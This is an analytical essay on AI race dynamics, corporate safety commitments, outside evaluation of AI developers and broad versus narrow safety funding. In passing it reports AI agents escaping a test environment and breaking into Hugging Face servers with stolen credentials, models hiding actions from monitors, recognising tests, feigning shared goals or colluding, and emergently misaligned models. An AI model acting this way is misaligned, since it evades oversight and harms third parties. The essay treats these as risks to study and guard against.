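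Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that the size of a catastrophe may not affect whether companies hold back from deploying dangerous AI, even if it would destroy them too. If a rival will deploy a dangerous system anyway, a company faces the same disaster whether it waits or not, so its decision depends only on what it could gain by deploying.

That conclusion depends on the company's caution having no effect on the total risk. In the models by Gan and by Armstrong and colleagues, caution has some effect, so fear of disaster restrains developers, though too little. It may also matter whether the race has already started. Tan contrasts the conclusion above with a 2025 model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, in which two players choose whether to start racing. In that model, mutual restraint can be stable if both players fear a disaster more than they value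 being first. If both models are right, preventing a race is easier than stopping one.

### An experiment with 338 people

Real people may not behave like the players in these models. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, recruited 338 people online and paired them as rival companies developing a technology. In each round, both players chose safe or unsafe development. Safe development moved a company forward 1 step, while unsafe development moved it 1.5 steps and paid more straight away. A race lasted at least five rounds and nine on average, but players didn't know which round would be the last. Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 units of the experiment's currency.

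A player who won or tied could then suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the race. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which the player had been unsafe, multiplied by their group's maximum risk of 10%, 60% or 90%. In the 90% group, for example, a player who had been unsafe in six of nine rounds and won had a 60% chance of losing everything.

The researchers' main predictions, which they had registered in advance, failed. People chose unsafe development about as often when the maximum risk was 90% as when it was 60%. The researchers added the 10% group later, so it wasn't part of this test. A separate measure of each person's willingness to take risks didn't predict their choices either.

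Players were more likely to choose unsafe development if their opponent had just done so. The regression coefficient was 0.607, so the odds of an unsafe choice were about 1.8 times as high (*e*^0.607). A player who would otherwise choose unsafe development half the time would do so about 65% of the time. Players who were behind also tended to take more risks than players who were ahead.

The first pattern is more convincing. It appeared in every version of the analysis that included the opponent's last move, while the effect of being ahead was statistically significant in only one of the two fullest versions. But both patterns came from exploratory analysis, and searching through enough data will usually turn up some pattern by chance. The regression also can't prove that one player's move caused the next, since each choice also depended on everything that happened earlier in the race.

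A more basic limitation is that every participant had a rival, so the experiment can't show whether competition made anyone less safe.

The setback also hit only the player who took the risk, whereas an AI catastrophe would hurt everyone. In Gan's model, each company has less reason to be careful when the harm is shared. Real people might be more careful when strangers could get hurt, so an experiment with shared risk could find either more or less caution.

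### What developers have done under pressure

Some developers have put in writing that their precautions depend on what their rivals do. In *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI reserved the right to adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first confirm that the situation had really changed, announce any adjustment and check that the adjustment didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk. It also promised to keep its safeguards "at a level more protective", presumably than the rival's.

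Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause. The conditions should keep safety standards from falling indefinitely, because a company must stay more careful than its least careful rival. But the least careful company can still determine how far the others lower their standards.

Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause on its own. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) argues that if one developer paused while others continued, those with the weakest protections would set the pace. According to Firstpost, the company also cited "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation. Semafor quoted an executive who saw no sense in making commitments alone "if competitors are blazing ahead".

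Anthropic now promises to delay a highly capable model, if necessary, when the company has a clear lead. It promises the same when every competitor with such a model, or close to having one, can make a strong case that its own risks are under control. Neither promise covers a close race against a careless rival, which is where the theory predicts the most danger. Anthropic says it would "strongly consider" pausing in other cases but doesn't commit to it. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz wrote that the company was basically giving up on hard commitments, though he preferred an open admission to breaking them silently.

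A company's own explanation is better evidence of cause than timing alone. But companies have a reason to blame competition, which sounds better than wanting more revenue, and a company without rivals would still want to sell its models early. Anthropic also wrote that the situation it feared "has not yet arisen", so it gave up the promise before that situation occurred. A weaker promise doesn't always mean weaker safeguards. The same policy commits Anthropic to maintain or improve its existing protections against known chemical and biological weapons.

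In April 2025, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut the time for some safety tests from months to days, under pressure to release models quickly. OpenAI replied that automation had made its testing more efficient and that it still tested thoroughly for catastrophic risks. Its framework from the same month describes automated tests that can keep up with more frequent releases, alongside slower investigations by experts. Whether shorter testing is worse depends on how much the automated tests miss.

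Several safety researchers left OpenAI in 2024, and Tan cites their concern that commercial deadlines were taking precedence over safety. One of them, Jan Leike, wrote that safety had taken "a backseat to shiny products". OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, agreed that the company had a lot more to do and said it was committed to doing it. People who resign in protest know what happened inside the company, but they are the employees most likely to be worried, and they can't know what the company would have done without rivals.

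Competition has probably weakened developers' safety promises, since two of the leading companies have said so or written it into their rules. There is less evidence that it has weakened their safety practices, and none of it can show how much more likely a catastrophe has become. Competition can also raise standards. Anthropic promises to make a significant effort to match any competitor that develops a much better safeguard, provided that copying it wouldn't cost more than it cost the competitor.

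### Common rules for companies

A company that slows down alone reduces the risk, but by much less than a rule for everyone would. When one of the three companies in Gan's model adopts the slow pace of the common rule, its rivals cut the share of computing power they use for research from 50% to 35%. The risk of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57%, which is 27% of the reduction from applying the rule to all three. A voluntary agreement to go slowly wouldn't last in the model, because each company would gain by breaking it.

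The closest thing to a common rule so far is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed on 29 September 2026. As Gan describes it, each company agrees to monitor its models, set up an internal team to check that the controls work, hire an outside auditor and have a board committee oversee the results. The accord has no penalties and doesn't limit how fast anyone develops AI.

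It could still make AI safer by getting companies to do more safety work. In the model, raising safety research from 5% to 25% of every company's computing power lowers the risk from 75% to 54%, even though the companies respond by racing faster. A common rule that delays them by at most 12 months would lower the risk to 47%. If a delay of several years is politically impossible, slowing the race has a much smaller advantage over funding safety work directly.

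Companies might also have legal trouble agreeing to slow down, because competition law restricts deals between rivals. Even the accord's regular meetings on safety standards may raise antitrust concerns. A government could avoid much of this problem by setting the rule itself.

The contest would also disappear if every company published its research findings immediately. No company could then get ahead, and in Gan's model they all slow to the pace of the common rule. This is consistent with Armstrong and colleagues' finding that knowledge of rivals' capabilities increases risk, because knowing that a rival is ahead is different from being able to use its research. But published findings would also reach foreign competitors, which Gan's model leaves out, and people looking for help with weapons.

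### Agreements between the United States and China

Rules for American companies do nothing about a race between countries. In September 2026 the U.S. and Chinese governments agreed to hold a regular dialogue on AI and set up a communication channel for serious incidents. Nobody had made clear which incidents would qualify, according to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026). *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) reports that the leaders' summit in Washington that month had ended without a formal AI agreement.

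Progress since then has been modest. On 11 November, *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), from the Russian state outlet Sputnik, reported that US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had announced the start of the dialogue. A day later, EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Develop Direct Alert Channel for Superintelligence Incidents* (2026) described the incident channel as still in development. The governments also planned to exchange good practices for testing advanced models.

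Later that month, Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen and agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). A week later, neither side had explained how this would work (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026).

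These steps could prevent a misunderstanding from turning into a war, so they mostly address a specific threat. None of them limits how fast either country develops AI. Bessent said that the military agreement had nothing to do with competition and that American companies needed to keep their lead.

An agreement on speed would also need verification, because even if both countries slowed down equally, each could gain by secretly speeding up. Each would want proof of what the other's data centres were doing. That is harder than counting missiles because, as Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) point out in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, AI is difficult to count and even experts assess its capabilities imprecisely.

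### Liability and limits on computing power

Tan proposes that companies agree in advance to share the profits of a breakthrough, so that coming second would no longer be a disaster. Tan also suggests that governments could make developers pay for the harm they cause. In Tan's two-player model, liability has to equal twice the cost of the catastrophe to each player, because both suffer it.

No company could pay that much. Its owners can lose only what the company is worth, so liability beyond that amount doesn't deter them further, and after an extinction no court would exist to enforce it. Tan replies that the threat of liability still deters beforehand, because a developer can't tell in advance whether an unsafe system would cause a moderate disaster or extinction. This is a reasonable argument for making developers liable for smaller disasters, but existing penalties, such as the fines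 under California's SB 53, are far too small to test it.

Governments have gone furthest in restricting computing power, but they have done so mainly to win the race. The United States limits which AI chips China can buy. AsiaOne reported that Nvidia's second-tier H200 was still the most advanced chip China could buy under licence. In November 2026 the US Commerce Department tightened the rules again, including for overseas data centres that rent computing power to Chinese customers. Bessent said that China had ordered few H200s because it was trying to develop its own chips, and that China was probably many years behind.

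Chip controls could raise or lower safety under the formula *s = Δ/e*. They may widen the American lead (*Δ*), which gives the leader more room to be careful, but they may also increase enmity (*e*). If the lead grows from 0.2 to 0.3 while enmity grows from 0.5 to 0.75, the leader's safety level (*s*) stays at 40%. Controls that applied equally to every developer would avoid this problem, but no major government has adopted them.

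### Reasons not to work on racing

A careful developer with a large lead may be safer than an even race. Under the same formula, a leader who is far enough ahead takes every precaution. Players who were ahead in the experiment also seemed to take fewer risks. Anthropic has promised to delay development if necessary when it is clearly ahead. On this view, safety-minded people should help the most careful company win.

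But the company has to know that it is far ahead, and it has to use its lead to work on safety when the time comes. Anthropic's promise applies only if the company has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a comparable model, and it ends if the company no longer believes it has a significant lead. The strategy also backfires if several companies each think they are the careful one, because they will all speed up.

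A company that slows down may also let a more dangerous rival take the lead. In Gan's model, a company that adopts the slow pace alone finishes about four years after its rivals. Putting that delay into the formula for the prize cuts its chance of winning from one in three to about 1%. The total risk still falls in the model, but only because all three companies are equally dangerous at a given speed. If the careful company is much safer than the others, slowing it down could make the outcome worse.

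Opinions differ on whether this applies to China. Rendall and colleagues argue that China doesn't yet appear determined to race to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, and that the United States could provoke the race it fears. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue that governments want AI for military dominance and that voluntary pauses by industry can't change this. They expect states to deter one another by threatening cyberattacks, or even strikes on data centres, against any project that might give a rival lasting dominance. Such deterrence wouldn't require trust, but a country that misjudged a rival's project could start the war that the threats were meant to prevent.

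The most practical objection to working on racing is that a funder may be unable to reduce it. Suppose a binding agreement to slow down would cut the risk of an AI catastrophe by a fifth, from 10% to 8%. If a large grant raised the chance of such an agreement from 5% to 5.1%, it would lower the risk by 0.002 percentage points. Companies with billions of dollars at stake and two rival governments will have far more influence on the outcome than a charity.

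The objection is weaker for work that governments would need done before they could reach any agreement. Neither the United States nor China can safely accept a limit on computing power until it can verify that the other is complying, and a funder can pay engineers to develop ways to check compliance without waiting for a treaty.

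## Does stronger oversight lower many AI risks at once?

A funder who can't slow the AI race might still strengthen oversight of AI companies by boards, auditors, regulators or whistleblowers. That could lower several risks at once, even if companies kept developing AI as fast as before.

### How one weakness raises several threats

Suppose a company is about to release a new model. One team finds that it gives better help with pathogens than the last model, and another finds that it sometimes hides its actions from monitoring software. The company has already announced the launch date, so a manager leaves both results out of the safety report. The head of safety asks for a delay, and the chief executive refuses. Nobody outside the company tests the model before it goes on sale.

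Each of these failures bears on more than one threat. The incomplete report makes both a bioweapons attack and a loss of control more likely, and it could just as easily have left out a worrying result about hacking. A capability threshold only helps if someone reports that the model has crossed it.

This argument came into AI safety from the study of industrial accidents. Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022), in *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, objected to the demand that every piece of safety work show which failure it directly prevents. In a complicated organisation, many conditions contribute to an accident at once, and some reinforce each other. Older methods of accident analysis leave most of these conditions out because they trace a single chain of events from a root cause to the disaster.

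Hendrycks and Mazeika call these conditions systemic factors. Their examples include the size of the safety team and its share of computing power, the amount of inspection, the cost of adding a safety feature, the judgement of a company's leaders and pressure from competitors. Another is safety culture, which is how the people who build a system think and feel about safety. They quote another researcher who says culture is "the most important to fix if we want to prevent future accidents".

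Hendrycks and Mazeika also break risk down into hazard × exposure × vulnerability. A chemical company can reduce the hazard by using less dangerous chemicals, exposure by building far from towns, and vulnerability by giving workers protective clothing. Systemic work can act on all three. If the terms multiplied, cutting each by 10% would cut the risk by 1 − 0.9³, or 27%. But they use the multiplication sign only loosely, and they don't estimate how much any factor matters.

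The argument has become more concrete since then. In 2023, Hendrycks and colleagues listed careless organisations as one of four sources of catastrophe. Other researchers have begun to ask which safeguards fail together, and in 2026 outside evaluators started working inside AI companies. But evidence of how much oversight reduces harm still has to come from other industries.

### Workplace inspections

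Comparing inspected workplaces with uninspected ones is usually misleading, because inspectors tend to go where people have been getting hurt. An inspected factory may therefore have more injuries than its neighbours even if the inspection helped. *OSHA Inspections Low Cost RCT Summary* (2014) warns that standard comparisons can give highly inaccurate results for this kind of reason. (OSHA is the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration.)

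California's safety agency chose some inspections at random, which allows a fairer comparison. *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared 409 randomly inspected workplaces with 409 similar ones that had no inspection. Injury rates fell by 9.4% more at the inspected workplaces (95% confidence interval about 2% to 18%), and the cost of injuries fell by 26% (about 8% to 51%). These figures imply that the average cost per injury also fell by about 18%, perhaps because the worst injuries fell most. The researchers found no sign that inspected firms lost jobs or sales, or were more likely to close.

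The study was only partly a randomised trial. According to a U.S. Department of Labor review, the researchers didn't have the list from which the agency had drawn its names, so they had to pick the comparison firms themselves, matching them by industry, region and other factors. Injuries had followed similar trends in the two groups before the inspections, which is reassuring, but the review still rates the causal evidence as moderate.

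A larger study found almost the same effect. *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting* (Johnson, Levine and Toffel, 2023) used a federal programme that allocated some inspections at random. Each inspection led to 2.4 fewer serious injuries over the next five years, a reduction of 9%. These workplaces were dangerous, since the figures imply about 27 serious injuries at each one over five years without an inspection.

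The benefit also depended on where inspectors went. OSHA and its state partners inspect less than 1% of workplaces a year and tend to choose those with bad injury records. *Making Workplaces Safer Through Machine Learning* (Johnson, Levine and Toffel, 2024) estimates that OSHA could have prevented up to twice as many injuries on the same budget by inspecting the workplaces where inspections were likely to prevent the most injuries. So a regulator whose inspections cover many hazards can still gain a lot from choosing carefully where to inspect. There are only a few frontier AI developers, so an AI regulator could inspect all of them but would have to choose what to inspect at each one.

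If outside inspection also cut every AI risk by 9%, it would be worth having. With a 10% chance of an AI catastrophe, that cut would remove 0.9 percentage points of risk, while halving a one-point bioweapons risk would remove only 0.5. But a Californian inspector enforces detailed rules on hazards such as unguarded machines and can fine firms that break them, while AI has few agreed rules to enforce. Workplace injuries are also common enough for a firm to notice when its precautions fail. The studies are good evidence that outside checks can change how companies handle many hazards at once, but we can't use them to estimate the size of the effect for AI.

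### Oversight of the Boeing 737 MAX

Formal oversight can also fail. Boeing's 737 MAX had flight-control software that could push the plane's nose down in response to a single faulty sensor. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had to approve the plane, but it had delegated much of that work to Boeing employees. Two crashes, in October 2018 and March 2019, killed 346 people.

In a 2021 settlement with the US Justice Department, Boeing admitted that two of its pilots had deceived FAA staff about the software. As a result, American airlines' manuals and training materials did not mention it. A jury later acquitted the one pilot prosecutors had charged. The FAA had legal powers that no AI regulator has, but it depended on Boeing for information.

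The same system did eventually stop the danger. Regulators around the world grounded the plane after the second crash, and the FAA kept it out of service for about 20 months. Oversight meant to prevent an existential catastrophe would have to find the problem beforehand.

### Who checks AI developers in late 2026?

For several years, outside groups have tested some models before release. OpenAI says in *Strengthening safety with external testing* that it has supported such tests since GPT-4. It gave early versions of its o3 model to the US and British government institutes and to private groups including METR and Apollo Research, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025). The outside tests of GPT-5 covered hacking, laboratory planning and deception, so one arrangement addressed several threats. But these tests examined finished or nearly finished models,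 and evaluators learned little about how the company had trained the models or used them internally.

Evaluators gained more access after an accident. In July 2026 OpenAI revealed that a swarm of its AI agents had escaped from a testing environment and used stolen credentials to break into servers at Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. OpenAI brought in METR to investigate, and METR published a detailed report in late August. In September Anthropic promised to let independent evaluators work inside the company with the same access as employees, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised the same.

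In November OpenAI named four groups in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*:

| Group | What it will examine | Scope |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against their developer, and whether safeguards would notice | Six people for four months |
| METR | Misbehaviour during training that OpenAI's own tests may have missed | OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, or training by reward |
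| Transluce | Whether OpenAI's internal tests detect deception and manipulation | Six weeks on site |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Findings mainly for OpenAI's researchers |

The groups have less access than an employee would. In *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (NPR, 2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, said that only two of the groups seemed free to talk to staff and that none could read the company's internal messages. Apollo can talk freely only with employees OpenAI has approved in advance. If anyone else approaches its team, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation.

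The rules on publication are also mixed. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes Apollo's account of them. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but it can't request a removal simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may disclose the refusal, so readers at least know there is a gap.

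OpenAI replied to NPR that no standards exist yet for this kind of assessment, that evaluators can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the arrangement over time. Mowshowitz welcomed the programme because OpenAI had started it voluntarily, but concluded that it did not meet Altman's promise. Both judgments seem right, since the evaluators can now examine training data and monitoring records that outsiders rarely saw before, but OpenAI still has a large say in what they see.

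The White House accord of September 2026 should extend outside checks to more companies. Its six signatories agreed on deadlines in early December, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026). By 31 December, each is to have an internal monitoring team, an external auditor and a timetable for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027, minimum standards for those controls are due and an independent board committee should have met to review compliance. There is no deadline for the auditors to finish. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, describes the approach as self-regulation.

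Government testers may not be more independent than auditors a company hires. The main American tester is the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, part of the Commerce Department. In November, PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported that its staff were informally reporting to an office of the White House, which raised concerns about its independence. The administration also wants American companies to keep their lead over China, so it may not welcome a finding that would delay a release.

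State law goes further in some respects. California's SB 53 requires large developers to report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger. If an employee who works on these risks reports a serious danger, the developer may not punish them for it. Developers must also set up an anonymous channel for such reports, but the law does not require an outside audit.

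### The dismissals at OpenAI

Rules about access matter less if employees are afraid to speak. In the autumn of 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, and the company and the researchers disagree about why.

OpenAI says the three researchers broke clear policies on handling sensitive information. On 2 October, Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Fires Three Researchers Over Alleged Sharing of Sensitive Information* (2026) described reports that some material may have gone to an outside safety organisation. A week later, according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), the company called the matter a "breach of trust" that an investigation had confirmed. It said the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", but did not say what the researchers had shared.

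The researchers say that OpenAI put its corporate interests ahead of safety. Korbak had been the company's technical contact for two outside groups investigating the Hugging Face attack. He said OpenAI objected to how he had communicated with METR, but gave him no details and ignored that talking to METR was his job. Balesni had been working with other companies to make sure AI systems can still be monitored. In a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups, the three said that he had taken care to remove sensitive details before sharing anything. They also feared that OpenAI's communication about the dismissals would discourage colleagues from disagreeing openly about safety.

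Outsiders can't settle this without seeing the messages. A company with valuable and dangerous technology needs confidentiality rules, and safety staff can break them. But a company could also use those rules to limit what evaluators learn. Even if OpenAI's account is correct, employees who don't know what the three did wrong have a reason to tell evaluators less. OpenAI could reduce that harm by letting a body that both sides trust examine the evidence and publish a conclusion.

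Whistleblower law may not cover cases like this one. SB 53 protects reports to California's attorney general, to a federal authority, or to people inside the company with the power to act. It doesn't list private evaluators such as METR, although they are now the outsiders most likely to understand what an employee is describing.

### When safeguards fail together

AI developers rely on several safeguards at once, hoping that one will catch what another misses. This approach, called defence in depth, works well only if the safeguards fail at different times.

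Suppose that two safeguards each fail 10% of the time. If their failures are independent, both fail together 0.1 × 0.1 = 1% of the time. If they always fail together, both fail 10% of the time, and the second safeguard adds nothing. For anything in between, with a failure rate of *p* and a correlation of *ρ* between the failures, the chance that both fail is:

*p² + ρp(1 − p)*

A correlation of only 0.1 raises the chance from 1% to 1.9%, and a correlation of 0.5 raises it to 5.5%.

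Adding safeguards doesn't solve the problem if they all share a weakness. Suppose each safeguard fails 10% of the time, including 2% of the time when a shared weakness defeats all of them, such as when a model has learned to recognise tests. Their other failures are independent. Two safeguards then fail together about 2.7% of the time and three about 2.1%, but adding more can't bring the figure below 2%. At that point, removing the shared weakness reduces risk more than adding another safeguard.

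Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, examined how far this applies to methods for making AI systems behave as intended. They took seven methods and asked which of seven conditions could make each one fail:

- Safety costs more than developers are willing to pay.
- AI capabilities become extreme or advance in sudden jumps.
- Models learn early in training to pretend that they share human goals.
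- AI systems collude with one another.
- Training on a narrow bad task makes a model misbehave in general.
- Judging an answer is about as hard as producing it.
- Good behaviour in training doesn't carry over to new situations.

| Method | How it is meant to work | Conditions that could defeat it | Unclear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human feedback | People rate a model's answers, and training rewards the ones they prefer | 5 | 0 |
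| AI feedback | An AI model rates the answers using written principles | 6 | 0 |
| Weak-to-strong training | A weaker supervisor trains a more capable model | 6 | 0 |
| Debate | Two models argue opposite sides before a human judge | 5 | 1 |
| Representation engineering | Researchers find and alter a model's internal representation of ideas such as honesty | 2 | 0 |
| Scientist AI | The system explains and predicts but doesn't pursue goals | 1 | 2 |
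| Iterated amplification | A person splits hard tasks into easy ones for weaker AIs, then trains a stronger AI on the result | 2 | 0 |

The first three methods are cheap and fit the way companies already train models. But they share five of the seven failure conditions, so a company that used all three would have much less protection than three independent methods would give. Scientist AI and iterated amplification avoid most of these weaknesses, but they are so expensive or reduce performance so much that competing companies are unlikely to adopt them. Dung and Mai see more promise in combining debate with representation engineering. In their table, both methods clearly fail under only one shared condition, which is that good behaviour does not carry over to new situations.

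These counts are Dung and Mai's judgements, based on reasoning rather than experiment, and they call the analysis exploratory. Some of the entries are debatable. Their table, for instance, lists iterated amplification as safe from deception and collusion, but their text says it may be prone to both. The counts also give every condition equal weight, though a method with one very likely weakness could be worse than a method with five unlikely ones. The overlap among the three cheap methods is more convincing, because all three depend on someone judging a model's answers correctly.

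Dung and Mai left monitoring, testing and governance out of their table, but consider them promising additions because they work so differently from training. But a company's management can be a shared weakness. Safeguards as technically different as a filter, a monitoring system and a set of pathogen tests can all fail together if an executive cuts the safety team to meet a deadline. Oversight could address that kind of failure, whereas adding another technical safeguard in the same company might not help.

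An outside check adds a separate layer only if it uses separate information. An auditor who sees only the test results a company selected will miss whatever the company missed or left out, as the FAA did with Boeing.

### Can anyone tell whether oversight works?

It is hard to measure whether oversight has made a company safer. A developer that reports more incidents than its rival may be more dangerous, or it may just be more honest about them. Workplace regulators have the same problem. The Center for Progressive Reform's *Updating OSHA Inspection Policies* says that choosing workplaces by injury rate alone sends inspectors to many firms that comply fully with the rules, and misses firms that under-report injuries or have dangerous conditions that haven't hurt anyone yet. Incident counts would likewise miss an AI developer whose systems could cause a catastrophe but haven't yet.

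There are too few frontier developers to repeat the Californian study by inspecting half of them. But evaluators could check randomly selected test results within each company. Suppose a company has misreported 10 of 200 results. An evaluator who reruns 20 of the 200 tests, chosen at random, has about a 66% chance of finding at least one misreported result. If the company chooses the 20, the chance could be zero. Random checks would also let people track the error rate over time, and evaluators wouldn't have to guess in advance which threat a company was hiding.

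Oversight can also become a formality. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) examines insurers, who have a financial reason to make their customers safer. Some have enforced safety codes and paid for research. Others have undercharged risky customers to win business, or encouraged customers to avoid liability by ticking boxes or hiding information. AI auditors could face a similar temptation to be lenient, because under the accord each company hires its own auditor and could replace a strict one.

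Trout's remedy is to require the main AI developers to insure against catastrophe, ideally through one specialised insurer they own jointly. That insurer would have no rivals to undercut and would lose money after a disaster. Trout works for a company that underwrites AI risks, though the company didn't fund the research. Like liability, the plan would be weakest against extinction. A simpler change for audits would be to have a regulator assign the auditor and all developers share the cost.

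The other difficulty is that inspectors need to know what they are looking for. A factory inspector checks for unguarded machines because people know how those machines injure workers. Nearly all of OpenAI's embedded assessments concern models that deceive people or escape control, though together they may look like general oversight. They could succeed completely without showing whether the same models help with pathogens.

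An auditor can check some things without considering a particular threat, such as whether the published results match the original records, whether anyone outside the product team has the power to stop a release, and what happened to the last employee who asked for a delay. But judging whether a biology test was hard enough requires a threat model and someone who knows virology.

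## Do unforeseen threats favour work on broad factors?

Some people who want to improve the long-term future see a major advantage in broad work because it might uncover unforeseen dangers, and the worst dangers ahead may be ones that nobody has described yet. For example, an auditor who compares a company's published test results with its records might find a danger that nobody was looking for, while a filter that blocks questions about pathogens won't.

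### Designing a telephone in 1500

Beckstead (2013) imagines someone in 1500 who reads a novel about a device like the telephone and decides to help future people communicate quickly over long distances. He knows too little about how such a device might work to draw a useful design. He would do better to become a teacher, or to oppose the political and religious forces holding back science, and leave the telephone to people who would know how to build one.

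As Beckstead spells out, the example works only if later generations want the thing, they are far better at producing it than we are, and we have no very effective way of working on it directly now.

Tomasik (2013) argues in *Charity Cost-Effectiveness in an Uncertain World* that side effects can change whether a good deed seems good overall. Seat belts save lives, for example, but the people they save go on to eat animals and burn fuel, and each further effect counted can reverse the judgement. Tomasik therefore prefers actions that look good across many scenarios, such as promoting peace, philosophical reflection and institutions that help people compromise. Gwern Branwen, quoted in *Broad vs. narrow interventions*, makes a similar argument for economic growth and scientific discovery, which eventually paid for vaccines and space programmes.

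These recommendations conflict when applied to AI. Tomasik left technology and economic growth off his list because faster technology might do more harm than good. Faster growth and more research would probably bring powerful AI sooner. So a funder who accepts that the future is unpredictable still has to decide which broad changes are improvements.

Beckstead's conditions also fit AI badly. People could leave the telephone for later generations to invent, but later generations can't prevent a catastrophe that has already happened. And people can already do some useful work directly, such as training models in ways that reduce deception. The second condition may hold, since researchers in ten years will probably know far more about AI safety than today's do. That is a reason to give them more time, as a slower race would, but not to give up on direct work in the meantime.

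Tomasik doubted that anyone could pick the right specific problem "more than a few decades out", but he accepted that a correct guess would be very valuable. Many people who worry about AI expect the danger sooner than that.

### Ord's two replies

In *The Precipice*, Ord replied that comparisons with earlier centuries are misleading because most existential risk now comes from technologies developed since the mid-twentieth century. Nobody in 1500 could have worked on those technologies as we can now.

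This reply is good but limited, because people can know that a technology is dangerous without knowing all the ways it could kill them. Nuclear weapons had existed for nearly forty years before scientists worked out, in the early 1980s, that smoke from burning cities could block enough sunlight to cause a worldwide famine. Diplomats who worked to prevent nuclear war had been reducing the risk of such a famine before anyone knew about it, while engineers who built fallout shelters mostly had not.

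Ord told Wiblin and colleagues that scientists discovered many of the known natural risks only in the past hundred years, and that he saw no sign that they were running out. But *Homo sapiens* has survived for about 2,000 centuries. If nature had a 1% chance of wiping us out each century, the probability of lasting this long would be 0.99^2000, or about two in a billion, so the true risk, including from threats nobody has discovered, must be much lower. We have no such record for AI, so we can infer very little from our survival about how much of the danger from AI comes from threats nobody has listed.

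Ord also replies that broad work receives tens of thousands of times as much money as narrow work, so an extra donation makes less difference to it. If the ratio is 20,000, a grant that would increase spending on a narrow field by 1% would increase spending on broad work by 0.00005%.

That ratio is about very general work, such as education. The broad work that matters most for AI is specialised, such as auditing developers, writing laws to protect employees who report a danger, and developing ways to verify that a country is keeping to a limit on computing power. Few people do any of this. Apollo Research's team inside OpenAI, for example, has six people.

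Targeted AI work is also a small field. The legal scholar Noam Kolt, writing while the European Union's AI Act was still a proposal, reported that only about 2% of papers at the leading AI conference concerned safety. But companies have reason to pay for some targeted safeguards, such as pathogen filters, because they would be blamed for an attack. They have much less reason to pay for tools that would help governments slow them down. Ord's point about money is therefore a strong reason not to fund schools to prevent an AI catastrophe, but only a weak reason to fund filters instead of audits.

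### How good were the early threat lists?

Enough time has passed to check some early lists of AI threats against events. Hendrycks and Mazeika's 2022 paper listed eight hazards: weapons, human dependence on AI, damage to public knowledge, badly specified goals, permanent lock-in of one group's values, abilities that emerge unexpectedly, deception, and power-seeking by AI systems.

A year later, *Model Evaluation for Extreme Risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023) listed nine abilities that developers should test for: hacking, deception, persuasion, political strategy, acquiring weapons, long-term planning, building other AI systems, awareness of being tested, and escaping and spreading without human help. Kolt's examples were closer to everyday uses of AI, such as drug-discovery software repurposed to design chemical weapons, or farming systems that ruin crops on a large scale.

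| Listed danger | What had happened by late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Hacking | AI did 80% to 90% of the tactical work in a state-sponsored spying campaign |
| Deception | Researchers had collected hundreds of mostly low-stakes cases from ordinary use |
| Escape from control | OpenAI's agents left a test environment and broke into Hugging Face's servers |
| AI that improves AI | Agents beat the best ideas of 28 researchers for reducing faults in small models |
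| Biological weapons | No AI-assisted pandemic; a trial of mid-2025 models found no significant benefit to novices |
| Permanent lock-in of values | Had not happened |
| Large-scale crop failure caused by AI | Had not happened |

Someone who used these lists to choose what to work on in 2023 would have worked on real problems, but the lists were much less accurate about the form those problems would take. For example, people who expected AI to turn amateurs into hackers were partly right, but within months a state was also using AI to hack.

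The lists also missed some threats. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley and colleagues trained models to write insecure code without warning the user. The models then gave malicious advice on unrelated subjects, and sometimes said that AI should enslave humans. Neither Hendrycks and Mazeika nor Shevlane and colleagues had listed anything like this. A developer guarding only against deliberate misuse could have produced such a model by accident.

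Another miss was the harm that chatbots could do to people in distress. Kolt mentioned chatbots that had promoted self-harm, but as an existing problem rather than a future disaster. By 2025, chatbots in the United States were mishandling an estimated 4 million conversations a year with people in distress. That isn't a catastrophe like a pandemic, but it affected far more people than most of the incidents in the table.

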